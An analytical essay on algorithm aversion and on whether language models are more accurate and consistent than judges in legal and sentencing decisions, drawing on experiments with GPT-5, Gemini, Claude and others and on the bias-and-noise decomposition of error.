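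Qin and colleagues probably did not rate sentencing decisions. Their list of included articles has one on police decisions, but no title mentions courts or judges. Sentencing would almost certainly score high on the need for personal treatment, because a judge normally has to consider the offender as well as the offence, including things like remorse, illness and family duties that may apply to no one else sentenced that day. Sentencing also involves emotion, but emotion does not seem to drive the pattern. When Qin and colleagues replaced the need for personal treatment with how emotional a task was, they found that people were not averse to capable AI in emotional tasks (d = 0.18, not clearly different from zero).

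Jackson Lu, one of Qin's co-authors, offers an explanation in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025). He says people want to see themselves as unique, and they think of AI as impersonal and working by rote, even when it has learned from a lot of data. Researchers use the term "uniqueness neglect" for the fear that an algorithm will overlook what sets a person apart. The idea comes from research on medicine. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) summarises the finding that consumers resist AI in healthcare when they think it fails to account for each patient's unique characteristics.

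Consistency could make this worry worse. Suppose a defendant is the only carer for a disabled brother. A system that ignores caring duties in every case is consistent, but it will be wrong about this defendant every time. The defendant would have a better chance with an inconsistent judge who considers them on some days and not on others. A system that counted caring duties and gave them the same weight for everyone would be better than either. But the defendant can't easily tell which kind of system the court is using, and may assume from experience with automated forms and phone menus that it ignores them.

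Judges may see the same task differently. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* notes that a recruiter may regard ranking CVs as impersonal work that AI does better, while the applicants consider it very personal. A judge who sentences hundreds of people a year might feel as the recruiter does about comparing a case with past sentences. But many judges would say that seeing the individual is the central part of their job, and the framework predicts that those judges would resist AI too.

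*Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law-journal article, reports that in a range of representative scenarios, consumers preferred to have an algorithm rather than a human decide about them, and that cost, speed and accuracy strongly influenced their choice. This finding is less relevant to sentencing, because a defendant facing prison has little reason to value a cheap decision and may not want a quick one.

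### Thinking the algorithm worse, or disliking it

People who reject an algorithm may think that it does the job badly, or they may dislike it even though they think it does the job as well as a human. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates these motives in a mathematical model. She calls the first belief-based and the second preference-based. In her model, a person judges a piece of work after learning who or what produced it and seeing some evidence of its quality. In simplified notation:

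aversion = w × (believed human ability − believed algorithm ability) + (dislike of algorithm − dislike of human)

The weight w measures how much the person relies on general beliefs about humans and algorithms. It equals the precision of those beliefs divided by the combined precision of the beliefs and the evidence, so it falls towards zero as the evidence gets more precise.

Suppose someone thinks humans are 10 points better on some scale and has a dislike of algorithms worth 3 points. If the evidence is as precise as the prior belief, w is 1/2 and aversion is 5 + 3 = 8. If the evidence is nine times as precise, w is 1/10 and aversion falls to 1 + 3 = 4. With perfect evidence, only the 3 points of dislike remain.

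For sentencing, this predicts that proof of accuracy should remove belief-based aversion but not preference-based aversion. The proof would have to differ from the evidence in Antoniou's model, because nobody can tell that a recommendation of 36 months is right just by looking at it. Judges would therefore still rely heavily on their general beliefs, but those beliefs could change if judges learned that a language model had a good record over many cases.

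Whether a model's track record would lead judges to trust it depends on whether they accept the standard used to measure it. A study might show that a model's sentences are closer to the average of many judges' sentences than an individual judge's are. A judge who thinks the average is too harsh would have no reason to trust the model more. Proof that the model gets the law right would be harder to dismiss, but it wouldn't settle how long the sentence should be.

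People can dislike an algorithm and still choose it. If the person in the example came to believe that the algorithm was 5 points better than a human, and w were close to 1, aversion would be −5 + 3 = −2, and the person would choose the algorithm. The meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues fits this reasonably well. The average effect was −0.23 where the AI performed as well as the human, which suggests dislike at equal ability. Where the AI performed better, the average was −0.11 and no longer clearly different from zero. However, participants may not have believed what researchers told them about performance, in which case some of the −0.23 would reflect doubt about the AI's ability.

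The trend over time is similar. In studies since 2020, aversion had disappeared from people's judgements of how competent AI is (0.02), but not from their feelings about it (−0.17) or their behavioural responses (−0.19). People's beliefs seem to have adjusted to better technology faster than their feelings have. The studies end in 2023, so they provide little evidence about current language models. *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, 2026), a more recent meta-analysis, starts from the observation that customers still tend to react more negatively to automated agents than to human ones.

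Information about an algorithm also affects some people much more than others. Sunstein and Reisch (2023), in *Do People Like Algorithms?*, found people about equally divided between a human and an algorithm when they knew nothing about either. A very brief account of the data behind the algorithm produced a large shift in its favour. The later *In Praise of Computation* reports that a significant number of people shifted when they learned something about the algorithm, but that a significant number did not. Those who shifted presumably had doubts based on their beliefs about the algorithm. Some of the others may have disliked algorithms whatever they were told, or the information may not have addressed their concerns.

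Antoniou's own experiment could not separate the two motives because it found no aversion. She paid 349 people in the UK to judge whether answers to economics questions were correct, and told some that economists had written them and others that AI chatbots had. The labels made no significant difference, whether the questions had a mathematical answer or called for judgement. With her sample, she had only about an even chance of detecting a small-to-moderate effect. The participants' futures also did not depend on the answers, so they had little reason to care whether the author understood them as individuals.

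Uniqueness neglect is hard to place in Antoniou's scheme. A defendant might accept that a model is right in nine cases out of ten and be convinced that this is the tenth. That is a belief about one case, and it might be true, but it could look like mere dislike because no statistic about average accuracy would change the defendant's mind. Other evidence might, such as a written analysis that mentions the disabled brother and explains how he affected the recommendation.

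According to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), one known way to reduce aversion is to present an algorithm as attentive to individual characteristics. The benefit is uncertain, because Zehnle and colleagues report averages of −0.13 where the AI recognised what was unique about a person and −0.24 where it did not, a difference that could be due to chance. The prediction for defendants is therefore less clear than the one for judges. Even if the model's average accuracy were fully proven, some people would still want a human to decide, and others would think the model had missed something about them.

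### Can laypeople stand in for judges?

Most of this evidence comes from consumers and online participants, who lack judges' professional expertise, and expertise can change how people use advice. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions and the same advice to 301 laypeople and 70 US national security professionals. Laypeople gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from humans. The professionals gave little weight to either, less than people usually give to advice. Among participants who received the algorithm's advice, the professionals made less accurate forecasts than the laypeople because they gave the advice less weight.

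*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites this experiment for the claim that algorithm aversion is often more pronounced among experts. That overstates the result, because the professionals, who lacked the laypeople's appreciation for algorithms, were also unimpressed by human advice. Logg and colleagues mention a similar result from the law, in which experienced attorneys estimating verdicts gave less weight to advice than law students did.

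If judges behave like these professionals, they will often stay close to their initial sentence and override many of a model's recommendations. Evidence of the model's accuracy might not change this much, because the cause would be the judges' confidence in themselves. But a study of 70 people in national security is weak evidence of what judges will do, and a judge with a long list of cases may welcome help that a forecaster in an experiment has less need for.

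Lay samples resemble defendants more closely, since most defendants have no legal training. But the participants in these studies were mostly thinking about products, investments or somebody else's problem, and none was awaiting a prison sentence.

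## Are language models more accurate and more consistent than judges?

In the airline experiments, researchers could easily check whether the model or the human was more accurate, because each state has a true rank. Court decisions rarely have a true answer, so researchers have compared them with what the defendant went on to do, the answer the law requires, or the average sentence of many judges. These standards can conflict. For example, a recommendation of 36 months may be lawful and close to what most judges would impose, but longer than necessary to prevent another offence.

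### Later outcomes

The best-known evidence that a machine can outdo judges comes from bail decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), whose study Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, used records from New York, where the law largely limits judges to considering whether a defendant is likely to miss court. They trained a program on data from past defendants to estimate that risk. The program used gradient-boosted trees, a long series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

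In simulations, following the program's estimates could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to turn up in court. The judges had particular trouble with risky defendants, releasing those with an estimated risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48%. They seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, often releasing risky defendants who faced minor charges and jailing safe ones who faced serious charges. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of risk, rather than just the next most risky.

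These figures are simulated because we can see whether a defendant misses court only if a judge has released them. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper. A judge releases 60, and 15 of those, or 25%, miss court. The judge may have jailed the other 40 because of something the records leave out, such as talk of leaving the state, and perhaps 30 of them would have missed court. A simulation that applied the 25% rate to those 40 would predict only 10 missed appearances, which would make the algorithm look much better than it is.

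Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of this problem because the courts assigned cases at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. If a strict judge jails 40 in every 100 defendants and a lenient judge jails 20, the lenient judge's cases show what happens when some of the people a strict judge would have jailed go free. No such comparison is possible for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so for them the researchers ran the simulation under several assumptions about what the judges had seen.

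Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the data with weaker assumptions about what judges are trying to achieve, and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Using an algorithm to decide only the cases where judges made such mistakes improved the results. Whether using it for every decision was also an improvement depended on how jailing was weighed against crime.

Other algorithms do less well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six risk scores that US courts use before trial. Given one defendant who will fail and one who won't, these scores rank the pair correctly 64–73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a study by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the Public Safety Assessment misclassified more defendants than the judges did, mainly by being too harsh.

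None of these systems was an LLM. Kleinberg's program learned a single task from data on defendants whose later behaviour was on record, whereas an LLM learns mainly from text. The bail study therefore gives good reason to think that judges' predictions of behaviour could be improved, but almost no reason to think that an LLM would predict better.

### The legally correct answer

The strongest results for language models concern legal correctness. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 US federal judges. In the case, a woman badly hurt in a car accident sues the friend who was driving. The court has valued her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Nebraska law would award all of it, while Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000. The accident happened in one of these states, both people lived in the other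 at the time, and the judge must decide which state's law applies.

Some participants decided the case as a Wyoming court, which follows a firm rule and applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Others decided it as a South Dakota court, which uses a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where the driver and the injured woman both lived. The researchers also varied which of the two deserved more sympathy. That made eight versions, and GPT-5 decided each of them 25 times.

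| Reached the designated answer | Federal judges | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm rule (Wyoming) | 10 of 13 (77%) | 100 of 100 |
| Looser standard (South Dakota) | 22 of 48 (46%) | 100 of 100 |
| Both | 32 of 61 (52%) | 200 of 200 |

Sympathy had no significant effect on either the judges or GPT-5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also reached the designated answer every time. Other models reached it at rates from 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 50% for GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout, slightly below the judges' rate.

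The judges had only 50 minutes to decide and no clerks or colleagues to consult. The 200 runs are also more like one judge answering 200 times than like 200 judges, as Posner and Saran acknowledge, and they all concern a single dispute with two possible answers. Even so, a score of 200 out of 200 is impressive on a problem that divided federal judges almost evenly.

Their earlier war crimes experiment had a less clear-cut result. The defendant, a military chief, had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he directed his help specifically towards the crimes. Spamann and Klöhn, who designed the case, gave some of their 31 federal judges a precedent that supported the conviction and others a precedent that supported reversing it. They also described the defendant either as remorseful or as having mocked the tribunal.

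The judges were significantly harsher on the unsympathetic defendant, and the precedent had no significant effect on them. When Posner and Saran ran the case 100 times with GPT-4o, the model's decisions depended on the precedent and not on sympathy for the defendant. The model and the judges differed most when the precedent supported conviction but the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 of those runs, while only about 40% of the judges did.

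GPT-4o did not always follow precedent, though. It upheld the conviction in roughly three-quarters of the runs where the precedent favoured reversal. These decisions were not necessarily wrong, because the precedent was persuasive rather than binding, but the model seems to have leaned towards agreeing with the lower court. It also worked from summaries of the precedent and the trial judgment, because the full texts were too long for it.

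GPT-4o has since been superseded. Most of the newer models that Posner and Saran tested on the same case also followed precedent over sympathy, but sympathy influenced Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-4.1 at one of its two settings, in the same direction as it did the judges.

### When a judge departs from the rule

Posner and Saran do not conclude from these results that the models are better judges. In the war crimes case, GPT-4o decided much as a group of law students had, and they argue that anyone who calls the model a better judge must say the same of the students. This argument is less decisive than they suggest, because students might be better than judges at applying a precedent in an exercise but worse at most of what a judge does. The same could be true of a model.

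Their other objection comes from legal realism, which holds that judges do not decide by rules alone but also respond to morality, policy and the consequences of their rulings. On this view, a judge who departs from a rule to avoid an unjust result may be doing the job well. A system that always follows the rule would then be more accurate by the experiment's standard but would sometimes make worse decisions.

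The car accident case gives this objection some support. The law called for the Kansas cap in 46% of the judges' cases, but they applied it in only 31%. They may have thought it unjust to leave a seriously injured woman with a third of her losses. The numbers are too small to be sure, but fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps on such damages, and in 2019, after the experiment, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the one in this case. Posner and Saran also doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer. If it has more than one, some of the judges' 26 "errors" there were legitimate uses of discretion.

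The judges' written reasons are evidence against seeing too much wisdom in those 26 decisions. In 14 of them, the judge wrote that the two people lived in different states, because the driver had moved after the accident. The law considers where they lived when the accident happened, so this was a plain mistake. The judges might conceivably have used a bad argument to reach a result they thought just. In the war crimes case, sympathy affected judges' decisions and none of them mentioned it. But confusion under time pressure is the simpler explanation for about half of the departures, and an LLM's recommendation could have helped those judges.

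The realist objection matters more in sentencing than in a dispute over which state's law applies. The law often allows a range of sentences, so a model's recommendation of 36 months and a judge's preference for 24 can both be legally correct. In that case, we can't use legal correctness to decide which is better.

### The average sentence

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study by researchers at the University of Haifa, compared the length of sentences given by GPT, Gemini and Claude with those given by 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The researchers tried several kinds of prompt, including some that gave examples and some that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. All the models' sentences were also closer to the judges' average than the judges' own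 sentences were.

The researchers accept that nobody knows the correct sentence. They treat the judges' average as a "conservative benchmark" and reason that a model that beats the judges by this measure must be closer to any plausible right answer.

A model that is closer than the typical judge to the average sentence is not always more accurate. Suppose three judges impose sentences of 30, 36 and 42 months. The average is 36 months, and the judges differ from it by 4 months on average. A model recommends 39 months, which differs by only 3. If the right sentence is 36 months, the model is more accurate than the typical judge. But if the right sentence is 24 months, the judges are too harsh by 12 months on average and the model is too harsh by 15, so the model is less accurate.

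The argument depends on whether judges' errors mostly cancel out, and sometimes they partly do. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second program to predict the judges' bail decisions, and following its predictions would have reduced crime more than the judges' actual decisions did. The imitation kept what the judges generally got right and dropped much of the variation from one decision to the next. But an imitation also keeps any mistake that most judges share, such as giving too much weight to the current charge. If judges as a group punish some kind of offence too severely, a model that matches their average will recommend sentences that are too severe.

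A defendant might also object that the average is the wrong target, because retired judges may reflect an older view of sentencing than the legislature or the public now holds. With only two cases, a model could do well by giving a middling sentence for the type of offence, even if the individual facts had little effect on its answer. It might not do as well on an unusual defendant, such as the only carer for a disabled brother.

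The Haifa result is still useful to a judge who wants to know what colleagues would do. It supports calling the models more accurate if accuracy means closeness to average practice. More data from judges would not settle whether average practice is right, which is a question about punishment.

### The same case, decided again

Consistency seems easier to establish than accuracy, because it can be checked without knowing the right answer. It means giving similar cases similar outcomes, and the same case the same outcome each time it comes up. A model would not have to be very consistent to match human judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum cases that found extreme differences between judges even though the courts had assigned the cases at random.

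LLMs are not automatically consistent, because they normally produce text with an element of chance. A setting called temperature controls how much their output varies, and zero gives the least variation. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme gave legal disputes to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 at temperature zero and asked which side should win. According to Posner and Saran's summary, some models gave inconsistent answers to the same question in up to 50% of cases.

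Newer models have since replaced all three, and the disputes came from appeals on which the judges had disagreed. Inconsistent answers about the same case are less alarming when the case could go either way than when it is simple. They would still be a serious problem in court, since the losing party could fairly say that running the model again might have changed the result.

Newer models seem more consistent. GPT-5 gave the same answer in all 25 runs of each version of the car accident case, although its temperature was fixed at the normal setting of 1. A second Haifa study, *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), had models sentence real criminal cases and found significant consistency when the same model sentenced the same case repeatedly. The models' sentences also correlated strongly with the courts' and were similar in severity.

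*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) is less reassuring. It tested two versions of ChatGPT 5, DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on short invented cases. In an employment discrimination case, awards ranged from $8 million to $35 million for ChatGPT 5 Thinking and from $20 million to $325 million for Gemini. In a capital case, ratings of how likely a death sentence should be ranged from 3 to 9 out of 10. The study is small, with about ten runs per prompt, and deserves much less weight than the others. But it suggests that a model may be consistent when choosing between two options and much less consistent when producing a number from a thin description. Sentencing also requires a number, although a real case file and sentencing law give the model far more to work with.

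### Facts and wording that should not matter

A model that always gives the same answer to the same case can still treat like cases differently if it responds to irrelevant details. This caused some of the spread in Liu's discrimination case. The models awarded roughly 1.6 to 3 times as much when the employer was a prestigious company, with no other change to the facts. The comparable figure for people is about 3. Most models gave similar sentences to a doctor who stole from patients and a receptionist who did the same, but DeepSeek gave the doctor about a year longer.

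LLMs are also highly sensitive to how a legal question is phrased, according to work by Choi that Posner and Saran cite. Posner and Saran saw something similar in the war crimes case. When they told GPT-4o to assess the verdict as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge, the precedent had a stronger effect, and the defendant's character influenced the answers for the first time. With GPT-5, they reworded the instructions for the car accident case to say that it was an experiment and that the facts had been chosen deliberately. GPT-5 still reached the designated answer every time, though this tested only one rewording of one case.

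A court might control the wording by using one fixed prompt, but it has less control over the order in which a case file presents the evidence. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, tested the effect of this order with six simplified Polish criminal cases. Each case had a part suggesting guilt and a part suggesting innocence, and the researchers swapped which came first. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 each rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10 in 720 trials. The human ratings used for comparison came from an earlier study of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople.

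The participants and models all rated the defendant as more likely to be guilty when the incriminating part came last. The table gives the average increase in points. In some trials, they also had to give a rating after reading only the first part.

| | One rating, at the end | Extra rating halfway |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

GPT-4o was at least as sensitive to order as people were, while GPT-5.2 was much less so. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes newer models will be more even-handed. But Bessis and colleagues could not reliably remove the effect by changing the instructions. Telling GPT-4o to take its time and reason carefully reduced the effect by about a third of a point, and telling it to act as a legal expert made no clear difference.

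Presenting every case in the same order would make the model's treatment of defendants more uniform, but the order would still affect its judgments. If the prosecution's evidence always came last, every defendant would look slightly more guilty than if it had come first, and a check for consistency would no longer detect this bias.

### Different models and better advocates

Even if each court's model is consistent, two courts could treat the same defendant differently because they use different models. The second Haifa study found that models agreed well with one another on real sentences. In Liu's embezzlement case, however, the average sentence for the receptionist ranged from 2.1 years with DeepSeek to 3.9 years with Gemini, and Claude gave no usable sentence. The Haifa models may have agreed more because they were predicting what real courts had done, whereas Liu's cases were invented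 and had no real sentences to predict.

Recommendations can also become inconsistent when a court replaces its model. A defendant sentenced in March and another sentenced in April, after an upgrade, might get different recommendations on identical facts. Judges are also replaced as they retire, but rarely all at once.

In a contested case, the outcome may also depend on who argues it. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, took 15 appeals from the US, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge dissented. Four language models of differing skill wrote arguments for both sides. Another model then read the facts with one argument from each side and picked a winner. The researchers tested 20 set-ups as the judge, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

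They assigned the advocates to sides at random, so an advocate's skill had nothing to do with whether its side had the better case. If skill made no difference, each advocate should win about half the time. For any pair of advocates, persuadability is the distance from an even split:

persuadability = |wins for A − wins for B| / (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100 and the other wins 25, the score is 50/200 = 0.25. A score of 0 means the choice of advocate made no difference, and a score of 0.5 means one of them always won.

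The judging model was persuadable in all 20 set-ups. The stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time on average, depending on the model. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time. The large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the less persuadable, with the stronger advocate winning about 60–63% of trials on average, compared with up to 70% for DeepSeek's models.

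Some persuadability is desirable, since hearing arguments would be pointless if they could not change the outcome. A low score may even be a bad sign, as Suttle and Lillis found evidence that some models seem hard to persuade because they can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. The cases were also hard by design, and an advocate's skill should matter less where the law is clear. Every judge in these trials was a model, so the win rates do not show whether the same arguments would sway human judges more or less.

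It would be more worrying if the stronger advocates won by style than by raising better points. To explore this, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the arguments lawyers had made in the real appeals, which should help a weak advocate that had been overlooking the best points. For the large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the summary hardly changed the stronger advocate's average lead, so the weaker advocates were probably not losing just because they had missed good arguments.

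Scottish Legal News' *Study* reports researchers' concern that AI decision-makers could favour parties with better lawyers or more sophisticated AI tools. In a criminal case, the prosecution might have an expensive system while the defendant relies on an overworked lawyer. Two defendants whose cases have identical facts could then receive different recommendations because one had better help. Courts already have this problem, and a model that always gives the same answer for the same file would not solve it, because the two defendants' files would differ.

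### What "more accurate and more consistent" can mean

Whether a language model is more accurate than judges depends on the task. Recent models are plausibly more accurate on legal questions with a settled answer, though the evidence rests heavily on one case. In sentencing, "more accurate" can mean only that the model comes closer to what judges do on average. A claim that language models are better than judges at preventing crime would rely on evidence about a different kind of system.

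Consistency depends partly on how the court sets up the system. With one model, one prompt and a fixed order of evidence, a court could probably get very similar recommendations each time it submitted the same file. That would benefit defendants whose outcomes now depend on which judge they get. But a model can also be consistently wrong. In the car accident case, GPT-4.1 applied the law of the state where both people lived in every run. It therefore got a perfect score in South Dakota and zero in Wyoming, where the rule was clearer.

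The newest model in these experiments is GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones. Newer models followed clear rules better than older ones and were less affected by the order of the evidence, so current models may well do better still on both. How easily they can be persuaded is harder to predict, because the parties will also have stronger models to write their arguments.

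This affects when an override counts as algorithm aversion. If a model correctly identifies which state's law applies, and a judge who knows the model's record rejects its recommendation without finding a flaw, the rejection can fairly be called aversion if the judge would have accepted the same analysis from a clerk. In sentencing, a judge who imposes 24 months where the model recommends 36 may have a good reason to depart from what colleagues would do. But a judge who has no such reason, and who believes that similar offenders should get similar sentences, gives up some consistency by ignoring the recommendation.

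## How does consistency change the errors people see and how they react?

The more of judges' error comes from inconsistency, the more a court loses by giving up consistency. Statisticians split error into bias, the average error in one direction, and noise, the unwanted variation around that average. A court that followed a consistent model could remove most of the noise and still give every defendant the wrong sentence. People would then see different errors from the ones judges make now, and might react to them differently.

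### Bias, noise and a sentence of 36 months

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote the book *Noise* with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, explains how the two parts combine in an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise here is the standard deviation of the errors, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. Each error is the bias plus a deviation from it. Squaring that sum gives the bias squared, the deviation squared and twice the product of the bias and the deviation. The product averages to zero across cases because the deviations do, so the equation holds.

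Suppose the right sentence for a certain kind of case is 36 months. Judges' sentences follow a bell curve with an average of 36 months and a standard deviation of 12 months. A model recommends 42 months every time, and the court adopts each recommendation.

| | Judges | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0 | +6 months |
| Noise | 12 months | 0 |
| Mean squared error | 144 | 36 |
| Average size of error | 9.6 months | 6 months |
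| Sentences more than a year off | 32% | 0% |
| Sentences within three months of the right one | 20% | 0% |
| Average time served beyond 36 months | 4.8 months | 6 months |

The model's mean squared error is a quarter of the judges', but it gives every defendant too long a sentence. About 69% of defendants would have received less than 42 months from a judge. Across 1,000 defendants, the model would add a total of 500 years of undeserved prison time.

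Squaring the errors gives large ones extra weight, so a sentence that is 24 months off counts 16 times as much as one that is 6 months off. It also gives a month too many the same weight as a month too few. Anyone who thinks undeserved prison is worse than undeserved leniency could reasonably prefer the judges here, because their sentences exceed the right one by less on average.

### How noisy is sentencing?

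Kahneman and his co-authors distinguish three kinds of noise, which strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* summarises. Level noise means that some judges are harsher than others overall. Pattern noise means that judges weigh particular cases differently, so one may be hard on fraud and easy on robbery while another is the reverse. Occasion noise means that the same judge would sentence the same case differently on another day. If the three are independent, their squares add up to the square of the total noise. The judges in the example might have level noise of 8 months, pattern noise of 8 and occasion noise of 4, which gives a total of 12 months, since 64 + 64 + 16 = 144.

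In the classic study, *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), interviewers visited 264 US federal trial judges in 1979 and asked them to sentence the same 16 invented offenders, each guilty of bank robbery or fraud. The judges learned seven facts about each case, such as the offender's age, criminal record and role in the crime. Among the 208 judges in the main analysis, the average prison term was seven years.

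Differences between the cases explained 45% of the variation in prison time, and differences in judges' general severity (level noise) explained 21%. The other 34% came from combinations of factors, mostly from how individual judges responded to particular features of a case. Judges disagreed most about how much more prison a robber deserved than a fraudster. The published figures imply that level noise alone had a standard deviation of about two and a half years. Each judge sentenced each case only once, so the study could not measure occasion noise separately.

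Some of this variation may be principled. Clancy and colleagues asked judges for the main goal of each sentence they gave, and a majority named the same goal in only three of the 16 cases. Two judges could both reason carefully and still give different sentences because one wants to deter others and the other wants to rehabilitate the offender. Whether that difference counts as noise depends on whether judges in that legal system are supposed to choose the goal themselves.

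Studies of real caseloads have found smaller gaps, although they measured them differently. Anderson, Kling and Stith compared the average sentences of federal judges with similar caseloads. The expected gap between two typical judges fell from 17% (4.9 months) in 1986–87 to 11% (3.9 months) in 1988–93, after federal sentencing guidelines took effect. Comparing averages captures level noise but misses most pattern noise, because a judge who is harsh on fraud and lenient on robbery can have a typical average. TRAC's *Examining Current Federal Sentencing Practices*, an analysis of more than 370,000 cases by a research centre at Syracuse University, still found large differences between judges in the same courthouse in 2007–2011.

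The guidelines became advisory in 2005. According to Kahneman, noise then returned to roughly its earlier level, and judges were happier. He thinks judges see their own sense of justice as the right tool for the job and will tend to resist anything that makes them more uniform. If so, some judges would dislike a consistent model even if they never saw it make a mistake.

A single model used in every court would give recommendations with no level noise, but it would also apply its own pattern everywhere. If the model were too hard on fraud, every fraud defendant would suffer, rather than only those who came before a judge with the same tendency. Pattern noise among judges would become bias against one kind of defendant.

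### Fewer extreme sentences, and fewer clues

Judges who keep the final decision will remove only part of the noise. Suppose each judge in the example moves a share w of the way towards the model's 42 months. The bias is then 6w and the noise is 12(1 − w), so:

mean squared error = (6w)² + (12(1 − w))²

| Weight on the model | Mean squared error | More than a year off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 144 | 32% |
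| 0.25 | 83 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 45 | 7% |
| 1 | 36 | 0% |

Even a weight of 0.25 removes a good share of the extreme sentences. Mean squared error is lowest, at about 29, when the weight is 0.8. Judges who give the recommendation most but not all of the weight would therefore do better than judges who always adopt it, because in this example judges' own views are right on average and offset some of the model's bias.

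Fewer extreme sentences should provoke less algorithm aversion in the narrow sense. Müller-Trede and colleagues' experiments suggest that people react mainly to blatant mistakes, and a recommendation that is never more than six months off would give them little to react to.

The errors that remain are also harder to discover. When one burglar gets 24 months and another gets 48 for the same offence, both defendants can see that at least one sentence must be wrong. If both get 42, comparing the sentences reveals nothing. Kahneman recommends that organisations run a "noise audit", which measures how much people's judgements of the same case differ and doesn't require knowing the right answer. At one insurance company, executives expected underwriters to differ by about 10%, but an audit found that they differed by about 55%. Such an audit would find no variation in the example model's judgements,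 even though the model adds six months to every sentence.

### One error, many defendants

Someone who discovers an error in a consistent system also learns something about its other cases. In Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, a team at a shooting arcade hits the same spot away from the bull's-eye with all five shots. Anyone watching would expect the next shot to land there too, and would look for a cause, such as a bent rifle sight. If the shots had scattered, a single miss would be of little help in predicting the next.

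Suppose a reviewer finds that a judge's sentence was 12 months too long. In Clancy and colleagues' data, judges' general severity accounts for roughly two-fifths of the variation in sentences that the cases alone do not explain. If judges as a group are right on average, the best guess is therefore that this judge's next sentence, in a different kind of case, will be about five months too long. The error gives no reason to doubt other judges. But if a consistent model's recommendation was 12 months too long, its recommendations will be 12 months too long in every like case, in every court that uses it.

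A judge who loses more confidence in the model than in a colleague after the same error may therefore be reasoning well. This complicates the test for algorithm aversion, which is whether people penalise the model more than a human. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* attributes aversion partly to unrealistic hopes of perfection, which lead people to see any algorithmic error as a fundamental flaw but blame human errors on circumstances. If a system is consistent, people are often right to see its error as a fundamental flaw, because a model that misreads a sentencing rule will probably misread it in the next case too.

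Even after people lose confidence in a model, correcting it may be wiser than abandoning it. A court that knew the model always added six months could subtract six months and remove the error, whereas no fixed adjustment can remove a judge's noise. But the court would have to learn how large the error is and which cases share it. If the model instead overlooks caring duties, its sentences are too harsh only for defendants who have them, and subtracting six months from every sentence would make most of them worse.

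### Do people expect a machine's errors to repeat?

If people reasoned this way without prompting, they would treat a machine's record as a better guide to its next result than a person's record is to theirs. An experiment by Herold and colleagues partly tests this. In it, 900 people saw identical sequences of successes and failures from an AI, a person or dice. Each participant saw every sequence and its mirror image, with successes and failures swapped. The researchers measured how much more often participants counted on another success after a mostly successful sequence than after its mirror image.

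The difference was 61 percentage points for human forecasters, 56 for AI and 30 for dice. The gap between humans and AI was statistically significant in Herold and colleagues' main regression but not in a simpler test. Either way, participants did not treat the AI's record as more informative than the person's.

People relied on past results least when predicting dice rolls, although the mechanism was highly consistent. A roll succeeded if it beat a threshold that participants did not know but that stayed the same throughout the sequence, so six successes in eight rolls were good evidence of an easy threshold. When successes came late in the sequence, participants even became less likely to expect another, as gamblers do when they think a run of luck must end. Herold and colleagues conclude that people see AI as "quasi-human", with some intention behind its results.

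So people do not seem to assume that a machine's errors will repeat just because it is a machine. The experiment did not test how they would react to the same error in several similar cases. The AI was predicting different share prices at different times, and a wrong prediction about one share is little reason to expect a wrong one about the next. A judge who finds the same misreading of a statute in five files has much better evidence that the error will recur, and may well expect it to.

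### The appeal of being exactly right

Consistency can also put people off before they have found a particular mistake. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, propose that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, so an increase in error from 0 to 2 feels larger than one from 10 to 12. People with this sensitivity will accept some bad forecasts to get a few that are almost perfect.

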